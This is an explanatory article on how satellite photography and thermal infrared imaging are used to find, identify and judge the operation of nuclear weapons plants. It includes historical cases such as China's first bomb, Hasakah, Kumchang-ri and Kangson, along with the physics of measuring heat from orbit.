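# Satellite and thermal infrared observation of suspected weapons facilities

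## What satellites are asked to show about a suspected weapons site

Analysts use satellite images to find plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons, work out what each plant does, and judge whether it is running. The United States has done this since 1960, when it flew the first successful Corona spy satellite, and for about four decades only a few governments had images sharp enough for the work. In 1999 an American company launched IKONOS, a commercial satellite whose images showed detail about a meter across, and anyone who could afford the images could attempt the same work. Some analysts now apply these methods to AI data centers, which also turn large amounts of electricity into heat.

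Imagery intelligence is information drawn from pictures taken by aircraft or satellites. It depends on signatures, which are observable features that tend to accompany a certain kind of plant or activity, such as a plume of vapor over a cooling tower. Images from orbit do not show plutonium or enriched uranium, so analysts infer what people are doing indoors from roofs, pipes, fences, trucks, water and patches of warmth. The central question is how much anyone can conclude from outside a building.

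### Finding, identifying, and telling whether it runs

An unknown site is hard to find by searching satellite images of a whole country. Iran covers about 1.6 million square kilometers, so one-meter images of all of it would contain some 1.6 trillion pixels, and a building of 500 square meters would fill 500 of them. Somebody usually supplies a hint about the location. Iran's underground enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, after the country's enrichment program had run in secret for some fifteen years. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, points out that an Iranian opposition group had to identify the location. Satellite images became useful to outsiders once they knew where to look.

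To identify a site, an analyst must decide what a building is for, which requires knowing the equipment each industrial process needs and the ordinary factories that resemble it. In *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (2015), Frank Pabian, a veteran imagery analyst, recommends labeling every such judgment "suspect" for low confidence, "possible" for medium or "probable" for higher. He warns that readers will take an unlabeled judgment as certain.

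Telling whether a known plant is running is usually harder still, because the building looks the same whether the plant is idle or busy. The analyst needs a sign of operation that is visible from outside. Zhang and von Hippel (2000) tried to solve this problem in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had announced that they no longer made material for weapons, and most of the plants were well known, but other countries had no way to check from a distance that the plants had stopped.

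The order of difficulty is a rule of thumb. A large reactor is easy to find and fairly easy to identify, so the argument is nearly always about its operation. Finding a small enrichment plant may be harder than identifying it or assessing its operation.

### Two routes to weapons material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split readily when neutrons strike them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes two ways to produce it. One is to enrich uranium, and the other is to irradiate uranium in a reactor and separate out the plutonium that forms.

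Plutonium comes from uranium-238, the isotope (variety of atom) that makes up more than 99 percent of natural uranium. Some of these atoms absorb neutrons inside a running reactor and turn into plutonium-239 over a few days. Operators then unload the used fuel and send it for reprocessing, in which chemists dissolve it and separate the plutonium from the uranium and the radioactive waste. Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) lists the full chain as a uranium mine, a mill, a purification plant, a fuel factory, a reactor moderated by graphite or heavy water, a plant to make the graphite or heavy water, and a reprocessing plant. An analyst can therefore look in several places, though the reactor gives off the most heat.

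If fuel stays in a reactor for long, part of the plutonium-239 absorbs further neutrons and becomes heavier isotopes that bomb designers do not want. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), weapon-grade plutonium usually contains more than 90 percent plutonium-239, while plutonium in typical used fuel from power stations contains 50 to 60 percent and is still usable in a weapon. A state that wants weapon-grade plutonium therefore keeps fuel in the reactor only briefly and replaces it often. Zhang and von Hippel give the heat drawn from each ton of fuel as about 1,000 megawatt-days in a plutonium-production reactor (one run mainly to make plutonium for weapons) and 30,000 to 60,000 in a power reactor that burns enriched fuel.

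The uranium route does not require a reactor. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235, and weapons designers typically want around 90 percent. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so an enrichment plant separates the two by their small difference in weight. Operators first convert the uranium to a gas, uranium hexafluoride. In a gaseous diffusion plant, compressors force this gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. In a centrifuge plant, tall cylinders spin the gas at very high speed, so the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall and the lighter ones can be drawn off.

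A single pass through a diffusion stage or a centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so engineers link many stages into a cascade. A stage's separation factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream, divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and R. Scott Kemp, writing in Physics Today (2008), give this factor as at most 1.004 for diffusion and 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge. Even early centrifuges can reach weapons-grade enrichment in 30 to 40 stages. The American diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, had about 4,000 stages, each with compressors to power.

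### Why these plants give off heat

Fission in a reactor releases both heat and the neutrons that make plutonium, so operators cannot reduce the heat without making less plutonium. As a rough rule, a production reactor yields a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day. The operators must also remove the heat continuously, even for some time after shutdown, or the fuel will melt. They use cooling towers, a pond, or river or sea water that they pump through once and return warm.

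Diffusion plants shed heat because compressing a gas warms it. According to Zhang and von Hippel, more than 90 percent of the electricity these plants draw becomes heat of compression, which cooling water has to remove. Centrifuges give off far less heat because a rotor in a vacuum needs little power to keep spinning, but their motors and supporting equipment still warm the building. Reprocessing is a chemical process, with some heat coming from the fuel's radioactivity and from the steam it uses. It releases far less heat than a reactor, and analysts monitor it mainly by other signs.

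The power figures in the table come from Zhang and von Hippel. MWt stands for megawatts of heat and MWe for megawatts of electricity. An enrichment plant turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat.

| Plant | Power | Where the heat goes |
|---|---|---|
| Two K reactors, Hanford, United States | 4,400 MWt each at peak | Columbia River |
| ADE-4 and ADE-5 reactors, Seversk, Russia | 1,900 MWt each | Natural-draft cooling towers |
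| Four Calder Hall reactors, Britain | 240 MWt each | Natural-draft cooling towers |
| Dimona reactor, Israel | About 70 MWt (estimate) | Cooling tower with fans |
| Cirus reactor, India | 40 MWt | Sea water in a bay |
| Portsmouth diffusion plant, United States | About 1,000 MWe typically, 2,260 MWe at full capacity | Cooling towers with fans |
| Lanzhou diffusion plant, China | About 86 MWe (estimate) | Cooling towers with fans |
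| Kahuta centrifuge plant, Pakistan | 0.1 to 0.5 MWe (estimate) | Air, with no large cooling system |

Plants differ in output as well as type, so it is fairer to compare them at the same output, about one bomb's worth of material a year. A 30 MWt reactor is enough to make that much plutonium. For uranium, the IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs) uses 25 kilograms as its yardstick. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that a diffusion plant would need an average of about 1.5 MWe to make that much at 90 percent enrichment. Habib calculates that a centrifuge plant would need about 1,000 machines of a Pakistani design, which would draw some 200 kilowatts in all and take up roughly 500 square meters of floor. The reactor's heat output is therefore about 150 times the centrifuges' power draw.

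The heat from a centrifuge plant is hard to distinguish from that of an ordinary commercial building. According to the Physics Today article, a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter of floor, comparable to a food-service building, while diffusion plants use 10,000. Zhang and von Hippel give a lower figure for the Portsmouth diffusion plant at its usual load, about 2,600, which is still roughly 16 times the centrifuge figure.

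Wood, Glaser and Kemp conclude that infrared imaging cannot detect a centrifuge plant. That seems too strong when the plant's location is already known. Pabian describes a thermal image of the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon in North Korea, taken in September 2014 by Landsat, the American government's civilian satellite series. The image showed a warm spot, and sharper photographs then showed banks of cooling units there. But the plant held perhaps 4,000 centrifuges, and the analysts knew exactly which roof to examine, so their success is weak evidence that imaging could find a plant a quarter of that size at an unknown location in a country.

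### What a satellite records, and how often

What a satellite can contribute depends mostly on its spatial resolution and revisit time. Spatial resolution is the width of the ground area covered by one pixel of the image. At a resolution of one meter, a car covers a few pixels, while at 100 meters an entire factory may fit in one. Revisit time is the interval between a satellite's chances to image the same place.

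Sharper images tend to cover less ground. IKONOS photographed a strip 11 kilometers wide, while Landsat covers a strip 185 kilometers wide with far larger pixels. Thermal infrared wavelengths, at about 8 to 14 micrometers, are roughly twenty times longer than those of visible light, so a telescope of the same size produces a proportionally coarser image. The resolutions below are for civilian and commercial satellites as of 2015.

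| Sensor | What it records | Resolution | Night and cloud | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | Reflected sunlight | Down to 0.31 m | Needs daylight and clear sky | Layout, construction, vehicles, vapor plumes |
| Thermal infrared | Heat radiation from surfaces | 60 to 100 m; 5.5 m in the mid-wave band (about 3 to 5 micrometers) | Works at night, but not through thick cloud | Warm water, warm roofs |
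| Radar | Echoes of the satellite's own radio pulses | Down to about 0.25 m | Works at night and through cloud | Fences, metal structures, vehicles |

Radar, thermal images and photographs cannot replace one another. Radar doesn't measure temperature, and a thermal image rarely has enough detail to show what the warm object is. At Yongbyon, the thermal image showed the location, and photographs showed the cooling units there.

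How often a satellite needs to return depends on how quickly the plant can produce material for weapons. Fuel in a production reactor needs at least several weeks of irradiation before it holds a practical concentration of plutonium. A satellite that passes every four days therefore has five or more chances to detect the reactor operating, which allows for some cloudy passes. A diffusion plant starting from natural uranium takes even longer, two to three months, to deliver its first weapon-grade product because it holds so much gas in process. Zhang and von Hippel judge a revisit every several days adequate for both.

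More frequent satellite passes would help analysts monitor power reactors. Making weapon-grade plutonium requires short irradiation, so a civilian reactor that repeatedly shuts down to change its fuel invites suspicion. With enough images, an analyst could count the shutdowns over several months and see a pattern that a single image can't show.

A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas and can be emptied in less than an hour. Because a cascade has few stages, operators can feed low-enriched uranium (reactor fuel) back through the machines and begin turning it into weapons material within days. Zhang and von Hippel add that a small plant might start and stop between two passes of a single satellite.

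How much the gap between usable images matters depends on what material the operators already have. A state with a stock of low-enriched uranium could do much of the enrichment work between one usable image and the next. A secret plant that starts from natural uranium would take longer. Habib's 1,000 machines need a year to make their 25 kilograms, and they would be spinning during most satellite passes unless someone stopped them each time. More frequent passes would be a modest help at best in detecting that plant. Companies that fly large groups of small satellites have been cutting revisit times to a day or less, but a 200-kilowatt plant in a plain industrial hall would give them very little to photograph.

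This gap matters more if many countries can build centrifuges. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of his work, R. Scott Kemp, who co-wrote the *Physics Today* article, has since argued from the history of twenty countries that nearly all states could build the basic machine, a 1960s design, without foreign help.

### Who looks

Governments have the best satellite cameras. By the 1990s, American military satellites could reportedly resolve details about 10 centimeters across in visible light. Governments can also compare their images with informants' reports, intercepted messages and other secret intelligence, but they seldom publish the images or the intelligence.

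The IAEA has no satellites and buys commercial images. It set up an imagery unit in 2001 to prepare inspectors for visits to declared sites and to look for undeclared activity. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency now uses radar, satellites with short revisit times and images streamed online from suppliers. It also reports that 191 states had inspection agreements in force in mid-2025. Where those agreements work, inspectors can follow up a puzzling image by entering the site.

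The rest are independent analysts at universities, research institutes and news organizations. Most of them once couldn't afford satellite images. Pabian reports that by 2015 an archive image covering 25 square kilometers could cost as little as $350, and Google Earth offered many images for free. These analysts have no right to enter any site, but they can publish what they find, and others can check it against the same images.

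The IAEA is in much the same position in Iran. It stopped its inspections there on 13 June 2025, when Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Iran has not let them back into its enrichment plants. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, the IAEA reported that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants. The agency knew where both plants were and what Iran had built them to do, but it could not confirm "the nature and purpose of the activities" without going in.

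The problem with a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, was finding it. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks began, and the IAEA had to cancel its first visit. A year later, the agency wrote in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) that it still did not know precisely where the plant was. After new attacks began in February 2026, the images were good enough for the agency to report damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, but it could not say whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium.

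## Recognizing nuclear plants in photographs, from Corona to commercial satellites

The IAEA lacked a location at Isfahan, but more often an analyst has a location and a photograph and has to work out what the buildings are for.

Interpreters begin with simple features, which Pabian lists as size, shape, shadow, texture, surroundings and changes over time. A satellite usually looks almost straight down, so a water tank and a reactor dome both appear as circles. Shadows give some of the missing information about height. From directly overhead, the Gateway Arch in St. Louis is almost impossible to recognize except by its shadow.

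To work out what a plant does, interpreters ask what equipment a process needs and check whether all of it is there, because shape alone is rarely enough. Coal-fired and nuclear power stations both have a generator hall, a large cooling system, a switchyard and power lines. But only the coal station has black heaps of coal and conveyors running to the boiler, and the nuclear station has ventilation stacks instead of smokestacks. The table applies the same reasoning to the plants in a weapons program.

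| Plant | Features that show from above | What else can look like it |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mill | Ore deliveries, round settling tanks, waste ponds | Mills for copper and other metals |
| Reactor | Tall thick-walled hall, ventilation stack, cooling towers or a pumping station | While under construction, any large building with deep foundations |
| Reprocessing plant | Long building with few windows, tall stack, waste tanks, a route from a reactor | Other chemical plants |
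| Gaseous diffusion plant | Very large halls, rows of transformers, cooling towers | Other factories that use a great deal of power |
| Centrifuge plant | Large plain hall, cooling units, steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride | Textile mills, warehouses, machine shops |

CIA interpreters analyzed a uranium mill at Steiu, Romania, this way in December 1961. The CIA (1995) later published their report in a volume on Corona. Using photographs from three Corona missions and some information from other sources, they assigned each building a step in the process: one received the ore, another crushed and ground it, a round tank let the solids settle, and other halls extracted the uranium and packed it. They based the layout partly on uranium mills they already knew, and they marked most of the labels "possible." They were confident that the mill existed and was running, but they could not estimate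 how much uranium it had produced because they could not measure the height of the waste heap.

### A wide search, then a close look

Interpreters used Corona to search large areas, since a single photograph covered thousands of square miles. The first successful mission, in August 1960, covered more of the Soviet Union than all the earlier flights by the U-2, a high-flying American spy plane. That mission's camera had a ground resolution of 40 feet, or 12 meters. The two buildings at Steiu that the interpreters took for treatment halls were about 300 feet long and 80 feet wide, so each would have appeared as a smudge about seven times as long and twice as wide as the smallest detail the camera could resolve. Later Corona cameras had a resolution of 10 feet and, from 1967, 5 feet. From 1962, paired cameras also photographed each target from two angles, which let interpreters see it in three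 dimensions.

Closer views came from another satellite program, Gambit, whose KH-7 camera flew from July 1963 to June 1967. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the camera's coverage at only about 120 square nautical miles (some 400 square kilometers). Its resolution was about four feet at first and two feet by 1966. Missions lasted eight days at most, and 30 of the 38 returned usable pictures. The camera had so little film and such a narrow view that its operators had to know where to point it.

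Interpreters had already used older photographs to write reports on Kyshtym, the Soviet plutonium complex in the Urals. In March 1964 they revised two of the reports using KH-7 images, which showed "details not previously discernible" in the waste plant, the power supply and the transport links. By July they had also refined their account of the three reactor areas and the chemical plant.

The interpreters then compared the site with a plant they understood. For Soviet reactors they used Hanford, the American plutonium site in Washington State. They knew the size and plutonium output of Hanford's reactors, so they could roughly estimate the capacity of a Soviet reactor of similar build.

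Transformers were the most useful objects to photograph at Chinese plants. The KH-7 often photographed sites at a slant to show the transformers' size and shape, from which the CIA could estimate their capacity because it already knew how much power Soviet transformers could handle. Capacity mattered most at gaseous diffusion plants, where the amount of uranium enriched depends fairly directly on the electricity used. Zhang and von Hippel give a figure of 1.5 MWe for a bomb's worth of uranium a year, so transformers able to deliver 15 MWe could support about ten bombs a year. This is an upper limit, because a transformer looks the same whether it is at full load or switched off.

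Interpreters also compared one foreign site with another. In May 1963 they identified a regional store for nuclear weapons near Berdichev, in Soviet Ukraine, largely because it had two cross-shaped buildings like one under construction at Dolon Airfield. The dimensions were similar and both sites had a drive-through checkout building, although vehicles would drive through the longer arm of the cross at Berdichev and the shorter arm at Dolon. The reasoning is sensible, but a mistake about Dolon could lead to a mistake about Berdichev.

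The method worked well on the Soviet Union's largest plants. When a U-2 photographed Tomsk-7 in Siberia (now Seversk) in August 1957, interpreters expected a uranium enrichment plant. They found one, along with a plutonium-production reactor and a reprocessing plant. Pabian quotes a CIA journal article's conclusion that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center that produced fissile material. Those sites were enormous, and Corona pictures could show vapor plumes over their cooling towers.

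Small or new programs gave interpreters less to compare. Corona first photographed Yongbyon in 1965, the year the Soviet Union sold North Korea a small research reactor, and had photographed the site 36 times by 1972. In 1980, an American satellite photographed reactor components lying near a large hole in the ground, where North Korea went on to build the 5 MWe reactor. Construction is often the best time to identify a plant, because the parts are still outdoors.

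Interpreters searching for a nuclear facility can also infer one that may not exist. In August 1963, CIA interpreters answered a request to look for uranium mining around Aksu in western China. They examined photographs from four Corona missions and found coal mines. They noted fences, a possible road checkpoint and work that continued through the snow, and suggested that the miners were probably prisoners. Coal of the same age on the Soviet side of the border contained uranium, so they calculated that the mines could have yielded 15 to 30 tons of uranium oxide if their coal contained any. They saw no uranium processing. If they had been asked to survey coal production, they would presumably have used the same pictures to write a report about coal.

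### How American analysts misread China's first bomb

The hardest test of these methods came in China between 1959 and 1964, when American analysts had good photographs of several of the relevant sites but still misjudged both the material in the first Chinese bomb and the date of its test. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the episode from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

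The analysts assumed that China would build its first bomb around plutonium, because the other nuclear powers had all done so and a simple bomb needs much less plutonium than enriched uranium. They assumed this even in April 1962, when they had no evidence of a Chinese plant to make plutonium.

In March 1963 a U-2 flown from Taiwan photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou in Inner Mongolia. That July, the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) identified it as a small air-cooled reactor of about 30 megawatts, with a plant beside it to separate plutonium. Analysts thought it could produce enough plutonium for one or two crude bombs a year. Britain and France had used air-cooled reactors to make their first plutonium, and Burr and Richelson think a resemblance to a French reactor misled the analysts. Baotou actually made uranium tetrafluoride, which other plants turned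 into the gas used for enrichment. China's plutonium reactor was still under construction at Jiuquan and would not run for years.

Fences and guards did not indicate a reactor in particular, because China would have guarded any part of its nuclear program, including a plant that made uranium compounds.

The analysts recognized the Lanzhou site as a gaseous diffusion plant because it resembled Soviet ones, but they underestimated what it could do. American planes had photographed the finished shell of its main building in 1959. In the same July 1963 estimate, the analysts judged that producing weapon-grade uranium would require at least twice the floor area, and they counted only two of a probable 38 transformers in place. They gave 1966 as the earliest possible date for weapon-grade uranium and 1968 or 1969 as more likely. Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory batch in January 1964.

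Officials at the American disarmament agency also used the size of the building to estimate that it could hold about 1,800 stages, when weapon-grade uranium required 4,000. The figure of 4,000 was reasonable. Natural uranium has about one atom of uranium-235 for every 140 of uranium-238, and at 90 percent enrichment there are nine for every one, so the ratio has to rise about 1,250-fold. The two streams leaving a diffusion stage differ in this ratio by at most 0.4 percent. In a normal cascade, each stage raises the ratio by only about half that, or 0.2 percent. A 1,250-fold increase therefore takes about 3,600 stages, and a plant needs several hundred more to recover uranium-235 from its waste.

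The 1,800 figure was therefore probably the weak one. Either the hall held more stages than its outside suggested, or the operators sent partly enriched uranium through it more than once. A photograph of the roof could not show which. Taiwan's intelligence services believed that Lanzhou was running in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have taken the report seriously.

The third site was Lop Nur, in the western desert. Corona photographed it in December 1961, but no one recognized it as a test site. By April 1964 a tall tower stood there. Photographs from 6 to 9 August showed bunkers, instrument positions and part of a circle, 19,600 feet across, scraped into the ground around the tower. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, said analysts were convinced that this was a nuclear test site and thought it could be ready in about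 two months.

They were right about that, but they expected the test to come after the end of 1964 because they did not believe China had the material for a bomb. They calculated that if the supposed reactor at Baotou had started in late 1963 or early 1964, China would need at least another 18 months to irradiate the fuel, separate the plutonium and build the device, so the earliest date was mid-1965.

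The analysts saw that the evidence from the two sites conflicted, and called it "incongruous" to prepare a test site so far ahead of the bomb. They explained this by the remoteness of Lop Nur and the uneven progress of other Chinese projects. They also allowed that China might have a reactor they had not found, since their photographs covered only about half of the places that might suit one. But they thought this unlikely, and they did not seriously consider that Lanzhou might already be working.

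Some people in the government disagreed. Two nuclear advisers, Albert and Richard Latter, complained to the CIA that its scientific office was wrong to assume China's bomb would use plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that anyone would put up the tower without planning to use it soon. He also had an agent's report that China's premier had told the leader of Mali to expect a test in October.

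On 15 October, Chamberlain (1964) withdrew the August judgment on behalf of the CIA's scientific intelligence office in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*. His staff had re-examined the photographs of Baotou and found that the site's power circuits were in place by March 1963, so the supposed reactor there might have started earlier than they had thought. Preparations at Lop Nur were essentially complete. He now judged that China could test at any time and would do so within six to eight months. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

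Chamberlain's correction moved the forecast in the right direction for the wrong reason, because it gave an earlier starting date to a reactor that did not exist. American aircraft collected debris from the explosion, and within days chemists had established that the bomb contained uranium-235.

Even then the analysts gave up as little as they could. In the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), they accepted that the uranium had most likely come from Lanzhou. But they supposed that Lanzhou had enriched it only part of the way and that China had finished the job by another process, using electromagnets. That let them keep their old opinion of the building. (An infrared camera on a U-2 had confirmed in December 1964 that Lanzhou was running.)

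These mistakes mattered because American officials were discussing whether to attack. In one study, the State Department considered whether saboteurs from Taiwan could destroy Baotou. An attack in 1964 would have damaged a useful part of China's program, but China could still have made a bomb from the uranium already enriched at Lanzhou. That September, President Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let the test go ahead.

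The interpreters could read photographs well enough to describe Lop Nur accurately and recognize a diffusion plant. But they based the rest of their timeline on one doubtful identification, at Baotou. Although they had marked many smaller judgments as uncertain, they did not mark their assumption about plutonium that way.

American analysts misjudged the progress of China's second diffusion plant because they lacked a recent good image of it. *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, published on Arms Control Wonk, a website on nuclear weapons policy, reports that in 1974 they expected the plant to become fully operational in 1975. Chinese histories date the start of its operation to 1970.

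### Commercial images and the people who use them

The first satellite images available to the public were very coarse. Landsat 1, launched in 1972, had a resolution of 80 meters. France's SPOT-1 reached 10 meters in 1986, and India sold images at 5.8 meters in the mid-1990s. With these images, outside researchers could locate a reactor in Algeria and the nuclear test sites of India and Pakistan, once they knew from other published information where to look. Pabian recalls one embarrassing mistake, in which a magazine published a picture of a livestock pen as the site of India's 1998 nuclear test.

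Commercial images improved quickly after IKONOS. By 2015 nearly 30 commercial satellites could take images with a resolution of two meters or better. The sharpest, WorldView-3, had 31-centimeter pixels, which gave private buyers roughly the resolution of the best KH-7 film almost half a century later. The CIA measured film resolution as the smallest visible object plus the space beside it, which takes at least two pixels in a digital image, so two feet on film corresponds to about 30 centimeters per pixel.

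The extra detail helps most with small equipment, especially at centrifuge plants. An analyst can measure a building and follow its fences and roads in one-meter imagery, but with 30-centimeter imagery may also be able to tell one type of uranium hexafluoride cylinder from another or examine the power and cooling equipment outside a hall.

Independent analysts have a huge supply of other people's photographs, which the Corona interpreters mostly lacked. In 2013, Jeffrey Lewis and Amber Lee used press reports, defectors' accounts and published pictures to locate a North Korean machine plant at Huichon that might make centrifuge parts. They matched buildings in the ground photographs to buildings on Google Earth. Pabian calls their case plausible. Nobody could have identified the plant from satellite images alone, because a workshop that makes centrifuge rotors looks like any other workshop.

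Old images are useful for dating buildings. Pabian uses the term negation date for the last image in which a building is absent. Even very coarse images can supply one if the building is big enough. Analysts used freely available images with resolutions of 80 to 250 meters to work out that Syria began building its secret reactor in about late July 2001. Nothing in those images indicated what the building was for.

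The IAEA uses commercial images under tighter rules than private analysts do. According to Pabian, its policy allows imagery analysis only for verifying safeguards, the agreements under which states open their nuclear programs to inspection. The agency also reportedly bars its staff from speculatively searching a whole country. This keeps inspectors from becoming a general spying service, which member states would not accept. As a result, the agency usually needs a lead from a government, a newspaper or an independent analyst before it examines an undeclared site.

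### False identifications and what corrected them

A photograph may make a wrong lead more convincing. The best-documented example is a factory at Hasakah in northeastern Syria.

IAEA investigators believed that A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology abroad, had an unidentified government customer. In 2006 a Kuwaiti newspaper claimed that Syria had a secret nuclear program in Hasakah. Lincoln Daily News (2011) reported that the investigators studied satellite images of the region and settled on the city's largest industrial complex. The complex closely resembled enrichment plant plans that Swiss police had seized from suspected members of Khan's network. The Washington Institute, an American research organization, wrote that some of the buildings matched Libya's former plans for a centrifuge plant almost exactly.

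By the time the suspicion became public in November 2011, the site was plainly a textile factory, and the question was whether Syria had built it for something else. Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011) reports that a German journalist, Paul-Anton Krüger, settled this. He noticed the names of textile machinery companies in photographs on the factory's website and began calling them. One call reached Jürgen Grobe, an engineer from the former East Germany, who said he had built the factory.

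Grobe, who had supervised the project from 1981 to 1984, described the site before he saw the satellite picture. The large hall held more than 75,000 spindles. Three smaller buildings beside it were warehouses, which differed in size because the factory blended two parts cotton with one part polyester and stored its finished product separately. The layout that looked like a centrifuge plant therefore had an ordinary explanation, though only someone who knew the textile business would think of it.

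Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the website, then checked the dates using a Landsat image from May 1984, in which the factory was visible as a faint blue box. Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer, Libya, was in January 1984, long after construction had begun at Hasakah. Lewis suggested that the Libyan plant might have been designed to look like a textile mill, which would explain the resemblance. Carnegie Endowment (2011) noted that no one had confirmed any sale of Khan's enrichment technology to Syria.

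Elsewhere in Syria, a building that resembled a reactor turned out to be one. Israel bombed the large square building, near Deir ez-Zour on the Euphrates, in 2007. According to Al-Bab (2026), its shape and dimensions closely matched those of a known reactor building, and what looked like a pumping station for cooling water stood less than a kilometer away on the riverbank. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the IAEA has now examined cooling structures uncovered by excavation there and confirmed that they are consistent with a reactor.

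At Deir ez-Zour, analysts had a building that looked like a reactor and a water supply of the kind a reactor needs. At Hasakah they had only a matching floor plan, and even an exact match in layout is weak evidence when the building is as plain as a centrifuge hall.

Mistaking a hotel in Shiraz for a reactor was a simpler error. Iran had told the IAEA that it would build a 10-megawatt research reactor in that city. Images from 2009 showed a round concrete base about 32 meters across at a construction site nearby, and it looked rather like the early foundations of the heavy-water reactor Iran was building at Arak. The base belonged to a 30-story cylindrical hotel, and photographs posted online and a website about the construction made this obvious. By 2014 the tower was nearly finished, so an analyst could have found the answer just by waiting.

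In 2015 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the opposition group that had disclosed Natanz, announced that it had found another underground enrichment plant, in northeastern Tehran. On a public mapping site, Lewis found a GPS track from a European technician who had visited the building. After contacting him, Lewis concluded that the building was most likely a center for producing security badges. A blogger then showed that the group had cropped its photograph of the underground plant from an above-ground picture in a company's online brochure. The group's success at Natanz made the new claim worth checking but was weak evidence that it was true.

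### Kumchang-ri

The most expensive correction was at Kumchang-ri, northwest of Yongbyon. In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had detected a huge underground project there. The agencies suspected that North Korea was preparing to hide a reactor or a reprocessing plant. If so, the North was breaking a 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium program. Satellites could show the digging and the spoil from the mountain, but a tunnel's purpose is very hard to determine from orbit.

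The United States demanded access, and after months of bargaining that also involved food aid, North Korea agreed in March 1999. An American team went in that May and found a large network of empty, unfinished tunnels. The State Department announced in June that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, either complete or under construction, and that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. A second visit in 2000 found little change.

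The visits resolved the question that had caused the crisis, but they did not establish what North Korea had wanted the tunnels for. Its plans may have changed in the nine months between the newspaper report and the first visit. Still, the layout of the tunnels, which North Korea could not easily have altered, was evidence against a reactor.

### The dispute over Kangson

Kangson, on the edge of Pyongyang, became the main test of whether outsiders could identify a centrifuge plant. In 2018 the journalist Ankit Panda reported that American intelligence officials believed it was a secret enrichment site, and he worked with Lewis and other analysts to find it in commercial images. The main hall is roughly 110 meters long and 50 meters wide, large enough for several thousand centrifuges. North Korea began building it in about 2002, when it was also buying centrifuge equipment abroad. A wall surrounds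 the site, and housing for workers is nearby.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, argued on the website 38 North in 2020 that Kangson was probably not an enrichment plant. He thought its buildings and surroundings fitted a factory making centrifuge parts better than a hall of running centrifuges. Such a factory would also explain the secrecy and a connection with the enrichment program, so much of the evidence for enrichment supported his explanation equally well. That year the IAEA wrote only that an enrichment plant at Kangson would be consistent with what it knew about the history of the program.

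I would put more weight on the officials' claim than on the wall or the housing, but the public could not check it.

North Korea itself supplied the missing evidence in September 2024, when its state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges at an unnamed site. Analysts compared the interior with satellite images of Kangson, including an annex built there earlier that year, and found the two consistent. The IAEA reached the same view in November, and in 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, referred to Kangson as an undeclared enrichment facility.

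As of 2026, the case for enrichment is much stronger than the case against it. Heinonen's doubts were reasonable on the evidence he had, because the outside of the building fitted both explanations and telling them apart took pictures of the inside. The match is still an inference, because no inspector has entered the site. Analysts nevertheless already use Kangson as a standard of comparison. In June 2025, Grossi reported that a new building at Yongbyon had similar dimensions and features.

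## How a thermal infrared sensor measures heat from orbit

The new building at Yongbyon resembles Kangson from outside, but analysts cannot tell from its dimensions whether anything inside is running. Some of the heat from a working plant reaches satellites as infrared radiation. An analyst who reports that a roof is 4 °C warmer than its surroundings is relying on a series of measurements and corrections, and a mistake in any of them can make a cold building look warm or hide a warm one.

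### From a warm surface to a temperature

All surfaces radiate energy, and the amount rises steeply with temperature. The power leaving each square meter is

S = εσT⁴

Here T is the absolute temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is how strongly the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and von Hippel put it between 0.85 and 1 for most nonmetallic surfaces. Bare metal has a much lower emissivity.

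At 300 kelvins (27 °C), a perfect emitter radiates about 459 watts from each square meter. At 301 kelvins it radiates about 465. The increase per degree is approximately 4σT³, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. To detect one degree of warming, a sensor therefore has to measure a change of about 1.3 percent. The signal is weaker in winter. At −3 °C, one more degree adds only about 4.5 watts.

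This radiation comes from the outer surface of the roof. Infrared does not pass through concrete or steel, so the analyst has to infer what is happening inside the building. A well-insulated building can be hot inside and look ordinary from above.

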